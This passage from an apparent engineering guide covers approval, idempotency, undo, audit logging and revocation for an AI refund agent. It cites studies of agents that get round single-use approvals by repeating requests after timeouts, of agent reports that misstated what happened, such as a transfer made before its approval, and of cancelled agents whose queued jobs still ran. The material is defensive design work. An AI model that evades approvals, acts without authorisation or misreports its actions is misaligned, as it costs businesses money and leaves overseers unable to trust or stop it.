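5. **Use up the approval.** In the same database transaction, the runner marks the approval as used and reserves €120 of the daily total. A second copy of the request now has no approval to use.
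6. **Execute.** The runner adds the payment key and sends the refund.
7. **Record the outcome.** The runner saves the payment company's answer.

The object that Dana signs can include the facts on which her decision depends. In UT Austin's quiz example, these preconditions are that no student has attempted the quiz and that nobody has published it. For the refund, the runner could add this field to the frozen request before Dana signs it:

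```
"preconditions": { "order_version": 7, "refundable": 12000 }
```

### When the payment company doesn't answer

Suppose the runner sends the refund request and gets no reply within 30 seconds. Perhaps the request never arrived, or perhaps the payment company paid and its reply got lost. If the runner tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a unique string that identifies one intended action, and the runner sends it with the request:

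```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Authorization: Bearer 7hQx2.mZ9-kT4
Idempotency-Key: ap_31c7-1
```

The payment company stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the company returns the stored result without paying a second time, so the runner can safely retry. The runner has to save the key before its first attempt. Otherwise, it would create a new key after a crash, and the payment company would treat the retry as a new refund.

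The agent can bypass this protection by making a new tool call after the timeout, if the runner gives that call a new approval and a new key. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three families on 10,152 simulated tasks, each with an uncertain outcome. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Because every task had an uncertain outcome, these rates apply only once something has gone wrong.

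Single-use approval tokens didn't prevent the duplicates, because the system issued a new token for each repeated request. Xu and colleagues' design, CapLease, instead files each approval under the action and the person's confirmation. A repeated request leads to the existing entry, whose state determines what happens next:

| State | Meaning | What the runner does with a repeated request |
|---|---|---|
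| Issued | Dana has approved, and the runner has sent nothing | Sends the refund once |
| Prepared | The runner may have sent the refund | Retries with the same key |
| Committed | The payment company has confirmed the refund | Returns the saved result |

CapLease produced no duplicates in the tests, including 12,000 trials where the researchers killed and restarted the software. An ordinary server database with the same entries did equally well, so the shop doesn't need a special token. Both methods depend on the receiving service honouring the key, and duplicates returned in a test with a service that didn't. With such a service, the runner should check whether the refund exists before retrying, and ask a clerk if the answer is unclear.

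The system must also recognise two requests as equivalent when the agent words them differently. In Xu and colleagues' tests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%. The fixed fields of `issue_refund` make equivalent requests easy to recognise. But a customer with two broken €40 items on one order may deserve two identical refunds, so the second needs its own confirmation. Without these safeguards, the system could issue the same €40 refund three times, returning the full €120 paid for the order.

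### Undo

If the shop can reverse an action, it has less need to ask somebody first. There are several ways to make a mistake reversible:

| Method | How it works | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The system accepts the action and applies it later | Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions | Nobody notices in time |
| Staged change | The agent edits a draft, and a separate step publishes it | New prices that a clerk checks before they go live | The reviewer overlooks an error |
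| Compensating action | A second action offsets the first | A corrected invoice after a wrong one | The first action may already have had consequences |

Khan defines an action's commit point as the moment after which the tool cannot take the action back, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. Delays and staged changes work before that point, and compensating actions work after it. The shop could hold large refunds for an hour before sending them. Once the money has gone, the shop can only ask the customer to return it. If an agent leaks the customer list, the shop cannot get it back even by asking, so it has to prevent the leak. Approval is most valuable for irreversible actions that are rare enough for a person to study each one.

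Compensating actions need the same checks as any others. If an agent can correct a mistaken refund by charging the customer's card, a hijacked agent can charge cards too.

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's progress, but going back to one doesn't undo the agent's actions outside the framework and may even repeat them. According to *Airlock* (2026), a replay in the framework CrewAI runs every later task again. Khan found that when the framework LangGraph resumed after a pause, actions from before the pause could run twice. A refund issued before the pause would then go out again unless the runner detected the repeat.

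### Activity records

If a customer disputes the refund a month later, the shop needs to know what happened and who allowed it. A useful record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Complaint 2291, broken lamp |
| Person | The customer who asked, and Dana, who approved |
| Agent | The support agent, with its session number |
| Request | The frozen request and its digest |
| Decision | Approval ap_31c7, signed at 10:02, and the policy rules that applied |
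| Outcome | Sent at 10:03, no reply; retried at 10:04 with the same key; refunded |

The runner should write the first part of the record before it sends the refund, because a crash could otherwise leave the payment unrecorded. It can list the outcome as unknown until the payment company answers.

These entries have to come from the runner, because it made the request and received the reply. The agent's account is only text that a model wrote, and it can be wrong, as the PocketOS agent's confession may have been. In the *Bank-World* case, the agent also failed the test's standard for honest reporting. The bank's timestamped journal showed that the transfer came before the approval.

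A tamper-proof log can still preserve false reports if the agent supplies the entries. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that keeps a verifiable history of agents' actions. For commands, however, the agent's side does the work and then submits a report. The system checks the report's format but not whether the output it refers to exists.

The record should also state whether the approval could have stopped the action, since the word "approved" alone doesn't show this. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) distinguishes approvals that hold an action before it has any effect from evidence that arrives only afterwards.

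After the action, the runner can compare the result with what the person approved. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a customer cancels the unshipped items in an order. The approval lists the items and the refund that should change, and specifies that the shipped items should not. The comparison can reveal a fault in the adapter that a check of the request alone would miss.

The runner's record doesn't show why the model made the request. For that, the shop can keep the agent's transcript, which shows what the model had read, such as a hostile email.

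### Stopping work in progress

At 10:05, Dana finds the customer's photo on another website and withdraws her approval. If the refund is still in the "issued" state, the runner cancels it. If it is already "prepared", the payment company may have paid, so the runner has to find out whether it did before the shop can try to recover the money. Xu and colleagues record withdrawals and preparations in the same ledger, so it is always clear which came first.

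Cancelling a task may not stop everything the agent has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who successfully cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process end. However, the agent had already queued a job in another system, and a worker there still carries it out. Cancellation is often only a request. *Airlock* reports that a system receiving one through MCP "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Khan found actions that took effect after the framework had reported them cancelled.

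In Zhu and Wang's solution, the system first retires the authority behind the task in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that performs actions then installs a fence, a check that rejects anything relying on the retired authority. The system reports "stopped" to the operator only when every fence is in place and it has accounted for all messages in transit. Otherwise, it reports "not stopped" or "unknown". In a small simulated test, a job that the agent had already scheduled still ran after cancellation alone, and after the system retired the authority without fences. With fences, the services rejected the job. The researchers didn't test the design with real outside services, and a service that offers no such check cannot confirm that the work has stopped.

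This gives the shop another reason to keep the payment key in the runner. Every refund passes through the runner, so a check there just before sending can stop any refund the payment company hasn't yet received.

The operator also needs to avoid stopping unrelated work. If the refund agent works for Dana and another clerk, withdrawing Dana's authority should not stop the other clerk's refunds. Separate tokens make this easier. In Claude Cowork, for example, Anthropic can revoke the virtual machine's session token without affecting the user's own login.

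Stopping an agent also needs to withdraw all its pending approval requests. Otherwise, a clerk could approve a refund at 10:20 for an agent that the operator stopped at 10:05. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires this, and also requires the stop to prevent any new tool from starting. It recommends testing the stop at each stage of the agent's work, and repeating the test at least thirty times while an approval is open, because such faults depend on timing. One of the stop tests on its own harness failed once in ten runs, and the developers never found out why.
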